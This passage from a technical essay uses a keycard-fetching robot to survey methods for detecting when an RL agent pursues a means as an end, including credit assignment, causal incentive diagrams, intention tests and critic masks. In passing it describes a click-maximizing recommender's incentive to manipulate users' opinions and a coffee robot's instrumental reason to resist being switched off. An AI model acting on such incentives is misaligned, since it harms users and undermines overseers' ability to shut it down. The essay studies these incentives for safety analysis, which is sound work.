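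The engineer can get the same number by starting from the runs that produced a parcel. She finds the share of those runs in which the robot had picked up the card, divides it by the share among all runs, and subtracts 1. This gives 100/50 − 1 = 1 in the locked building and 50/50 − 1 = 0 in the open one. She can do this separately for parcels and samples, which fits well with a critic split by reward source.

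Meulemans and colleagues developed their method because an earlier one, hindsight credit assignment, measures how much an action contributes to reaching a state, and states usually contain details unrelated to the reward. In the open building, the robot can reach the state "in the storeroom, holding the card" only by picking up the card, so the earlier method would give the pickup a coefficient of 1 even though the card is useless. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the earlier method gives the same learning signal as REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that credits every action with all the reward that follows it.

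They also prove that their learning signal is correct on average if the coefficients are exact and the description of the outcome contains everything needed to predict the reward. In a simplified setting with one decision and one moment of reward, the signal is least noisy when the description contains nothing else. They tested COCOA in a corridor where the agent has to pick up a key and later open a door for a reward. As they moved the key and the door farther apart, COCOA kept performing well while the other methods got worse.

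(*Counterfactual credit assignment* is also the name of a different method. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) estimates what return other actions would have brought under the same external conditions, and uses that estimate to reduce noise in training.)

COCOA also requires the robot's behavior to vary. If the robot picks up the card on every run, the coefficient is 1 / 1 − 1 = 0 in both buildings. Assigning credit to actions also can't identify a means that the robot has without acting. If someone else charges the battery overnight, the robot has taken no charging action that could receive credit.

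### Causal definitions of an instrumental goal

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) starts from a causal influence diagram of the environment instead of from an agent's experience. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility (what it is trying to maximize), and others for relevant facts. Arrows run from each node to the nodes it directly affects. In the locked building, arrows lead from the robot's choice of route to "has the card", from there to "gets into the storeroom", and from there to the reward. In the open building, no arrow leaves "has the card".

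An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a fact X if, under every optimal policy,

E[ U_{X_d} ] ≠ E[ U ]

where U is the utility, and U_{X_d} is what the utility would be if X turned out as it would under a different decision d, while everything else went on as before. Let d be the decision to stay in the corridor, so that the robot never gets the card. In the locked building, the robot then drives its usual route without a card, and its utility is 0 instead of 13.05. In the open building, both sides are 13.05. The definition therefore ignores things that always happen on the way but make no difference.

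It corresponds to the removal comparison with a fixed policy. In the building with the back entrance, the robot would still have an incentive on the card, and the two sides would differ by 13.05, not 2.48.

The diagram alone determines whether such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. No choice of numbers can create the incentive without such a path. If the path exists, at least one choice of numbers creates the incentive, but the actual environment may have different numbers.

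Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts and tries to maximize clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change what the user thinks. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but the system can't influence them, so it has no incentive to change them. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. The posts can then no longer affect the reward by changing the user's opinions, provided that the model's predictions don't already include the effect of earlier posts.

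The clicks also lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the criterion picks out the end along with the means. It tests what an agent has reason to control, which includes both. Everitt and colleagues list other limits. Their results cover a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. The results don't compare the strength of incentives, and relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams. The causal relationships must also be known, so someone has to tell the engineer whether to draw an arrow from the card to the door.

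The theory also describes optimal policies. In the building with the changed lock, no path leads from the card to the reward, so the diagram correctly shows that the robot has no incentive to fetch the card, but a robot with a stale critic may still fetch it.

### Would the robot skip the card if it already had one?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it once that action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

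In another example, a robot must get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off in order to fetch coffee. The robot could skip any of these steps if its result were guaranteed anyway, so by this definition it intends all of them. The definition therefore includes instrumental goals, and Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive.

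Suppose the robot's keycard hangs in a side room, one step off the corridor. In the locked building, the robot makes the detour to get it. If somebody hands the robot a card at the start, driving straight on becomes at least as good as the detour, so by this test the robot intended to get the card. Giving the robot a card is often safer than taking one away, because the engineer can run the test without leaving the robot stranded.

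Supplying one outcome does not always make a detour unnecessary. If the robot gets both its card and its charge in the side room, it must still go there for the charge after being handed the card. The full definition therefore uses a smallest set of outcomes that together would make another policy just as good. The researchers say that checking every such set is infeasible in practice.

They also give a version that relies only on behavior, in which an agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does once that outcome is guaranteed. The two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. They tried the behavioral version on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana", and added that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered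 the user towards "monkey" until the user said it, then towards "banana". In a separate trial without the monkey condition, GPT-4 kept pursuing "banana" after the user said "apple" instead. These individual conversations illustrate the definition but don't measure how often the model behaves this way.

Another conversation shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English. When the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. By the behavioral definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it changed its behavior once he had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the added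 sentence did more than guarantee that the user had the knowledge.

Like the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, this definition covers ends as well as means. Under it, Bob intends to get the insurance money, and the coffee robot intends to fetch the coffee. A robot that collected cards for their own sake would also skip the side room if it already had the only card it wanted. To tell it apart from a robot that wants parcels, the engineer can guarantee the ends, the parcel and the sample, instead of the card. If the robot still makes the detour for the card, it isn't fetching the card to get the parcel or the sample.

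### Stored value and recomputed value

The engineer can also look for a terminalized means in the critic. In the building with the changed lock, a frozen critic still has a parcel component of 10 in the card cell. She puts the robot in that cell in a simulator with the new lock, lets it follow its policy, and adds up the discounted parcel rewards, which total 0. The gap between the stored and recomputed values is 10 for parcels and 4.5 for samples.

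This comparison shows that the value called "parcel" no longer corresponds to any parcels, which the component's name alone would not reveal. Both gaps would be zero in the locked building with the old lock.

But critics are often wrong for reasons unrelated to means. A neural network may overestimate the value of any place that looks unlike its training data, and a critic that is still learning lags behind its policy. The engineer therefore needs a comparison. Suppose the robot's critic is a network, and the company repainted the building when it changed the lock. The network's parcel component in the card cell is 10 with the card in hand and 7 without it.

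| Card cell, new lock | Stored parcel component | Recomputed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the card | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Without the card | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Only 3 of the 10 depend on the card. The other 7 could come from the paint, or from the network responding only weakly to the card. If she had measured only the top row, she would have attributed the whole gap to the card.

A gap that depends entirely on the card is still an estimation error. It shows that the critic's prediction is out of date, but the prediction would also be out of date in a robot that is about to correct it. Like the robot's behavior, the gap is evidence against a simple mistake only if it persists while the critic keeps learning from failed attempts.

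A card can also be an end without causing a gap between the stored and recomputed values. If the reward includes a bonus for the card, an accurate critic predicts the bonus, and the two values agree. The comparison detects faults in what the agent has learned, not in what it is rewarded for. It can also miss faults in the actor. In an actor–critic robot, the critic may have lowered the card's value to zero while the actor keeps fetching it, much as the CoinRun agent ran on through the wall where its critic's estimate had peaked.

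### Does it still fetch the card when the parcel is out of reach?

The engineer therefore also has to watch what the robot does when the card plainly can't help. A new lock is a poor choice for this test because it may look like the old one, so a robot that fetches the card may not know that anything has changed.

Suppose she bricks up the storeroom doorway, which the robot can see from the corridor. The card still hangs in the side room, and using the hatch in the corridor still yields a smaller parcel, worth 7, and ends the run. Going to the side room and back takes two steps, so a robot that first fetches the card, which it can no longer use, gets 0.81 × 7 = 5.67, or 1.33 less than if it had gone straight to the hatch.

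| What the robot does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Uses the hatch straight away | It fetched the card only to get into the storeroom |
| Fetches the card and drives to the bricked-up doorway | It hasn't registered the change, or it is repeating its old route |
| Fetches the card, then uses the hatch | It has given up on the storeroom but not on the card |

The last case is the most informative because the robot's use of the hatch is evidence that it has registered the bricks. If there were no hatch, a robot that fetched the card and then stood still would be harder to interpret.

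Even then, there are other explanations. Turning into the side room may be a habit of movement that has little to do with the card, which the engineer can check by hanging the card somewhere else. The card may open another door she has forgotten. The robot may also have learned that blocked doorways tend to reopen, in which case keeping a card is sensible. She can rule out some of these explanations by repeating the test while the robot continues to learn. If it has many chances to learn that the detour lowers its return by 1.33 and brings no benefit, but still goes wherever the card is, it is reasonable to say that it values the card for itself.

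Published evidence on this is incomplete. Ward and colleagues reinterpret the CoinRun experiments as a test of intention. Getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's behavior, because the agent ignored even a coin directly in front of it. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route. These tests show what an agent was pursuing, but not whether it valued a means for itself, because the end of the level was never a means to the coin. The key-maze agents come closer because they kept collecting keys they had no chests for, but they were not learning at the time.

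### Which parts of the picture does a component use?

All these tests treat the robot as a black box. One could instead examine the network to find which parts of its input affect each component. If the parcel component depends on the card, the card is at least a candidate for an instrumental subgoal.

Saliency maps are the most common tool for this, and they can mislead. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* calls them insufficient because people draw highly subjective conclusions from them. Lu and colleagues describe a map from *Breakout* that highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, as if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When researchers mirrored the bricks, the highlighting disappeared, although the tunnel was still there.

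Lu and colleagues trained a split critic on the Atari game *Gopher*, in which a farmer protects carrots by hitting a gopher and filling its holes. In one example, the saliency map for the hole-filling component highlighted the scoreboard. The score goes up because the farmer fills a hole, so the map highlighted an effect of the reward instead of a cause. The researchers suggest that the component distorts the causal order by compressing everything that will happen later into one number. When the network also had to predict the immediate reward, the map for that prediction highlighted more relevant areas, though not very precisely.

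Their masks are an attempt to do better. Each mask hides most of the picture. Training pushes it to leave visible only as much as the prediction needs, and pushes different masks to overlap as little as possible. The researchers also disturb parts of the picture they already know to be irrelevant, such as the scoreboard, and train the network to ignore those parts.

The researchers tried two versions. R-Mask learns to predict the immediate reward from the masked pictures, while Q-Mask trains each component of the critic on its own masked picture. In *Gopher*, R-Mask's masks settled on the farmer and the gopher, and an agent that saw only the masked pictures chose the same action as with the full picture 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Q-Mask's masks were less distinct and included irrelevant objects. But Q-Mask did better in a small grid with a monster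 and a treasure, where the researchers knew the right answer. Its average error score was 0.51, against 1.91 for R-Mask, and the researchers count anything below 1 as a good mask.

Neither version is ideal for finding means. R-Mask predicts only the next reward, so it can pick out the card on the step through the door, but nothing trains it to do so earlier. Q-Mask looks at long-term value, where means matter most, but was less reliable than R-Mask in the larger games. Lu and colleagues also report that reward predictions were less accurate when one reward depended on another. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, an energy pill is both an end and a means, because eating it earns a small reward and turns the ghosts blue, so that Ms. Pac-Man can eat them for a larger one.

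Even a perfect mask would show only what the component depends on. Changing the building's lock doesn't change how much the frozen critic's parcel component depends on the card, so the mask would be the same before and after. The engineer could use it to see where in the network the value comes from, but not whether the value is still justified.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Gottesman and colleagues that might help with that. It looks for the recorded steps whose removal from the data would most change the estimated action values. If the card's value depended entirely on trips from before the lock changed, the engineer would have good reason to recompute it. The survey describes the method as a way to find out whether there is enough data and what kind is missing, so this would be a new use.

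### What the engineer has to supply

No test in this section starts from the components alone.

| Test | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Remove the card | A named candidate, and a simulator or a safe trial in the building |
| Remove the card and let the policy adapt | The same, plus retraining or a planner |
| Shapley values | A list of candidates and results for many combinations of them |
| COCOA's contribution coefficients | Records in which the robot sometimes acts differently |
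| Causal influence diagram | The causal links themselves |
| Guarantee an outcome | A way to provide it without changing anything else that matters |
| Compare stored and recomputed value | A simulator of the changed building, and a control without the card |
| Put the end out of reach | A change that the robot can perceive, and something better for it to do |
| Masks | Several reward terms, and training data with and without the card |

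For rare states, the engineer should trust rewards that the robot collects in a trial over values that the critic predicts. She could avoid running the simulator by taking the critic's parcel component for the card cell with the card and subtracting the component for the same cell without it. In the locked building, the correct answer is 10 − 0 = 10. But a robot that picks up the card on every run never experiences the second state. If a neural network predicts 6 there because the two states look alike, the subtraction gives 4, and the card seems less than half as important as it is.

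A simulator has a similar weakness. If its programmer didn't know about the lock, the simulated door opens for everyone, so removing the card has no effect and the test gives a precise but wrong result. A trial in the real building avoids this problem, but some trials would be too dangerous to run, such as disabling a robot's brakes to see what it does.

Masks could at least help identify candidates. The engineer could train them on varied runs, list the objects they pick out, and remove those objects one by one. This would catch a card, a key or a fuel gauge, as long as it appears in the robot's input and varies between runs. But it would miss the power supply, because a network trained only on pictures taken while the robot was switched on could not learn from them that being on made a difference.
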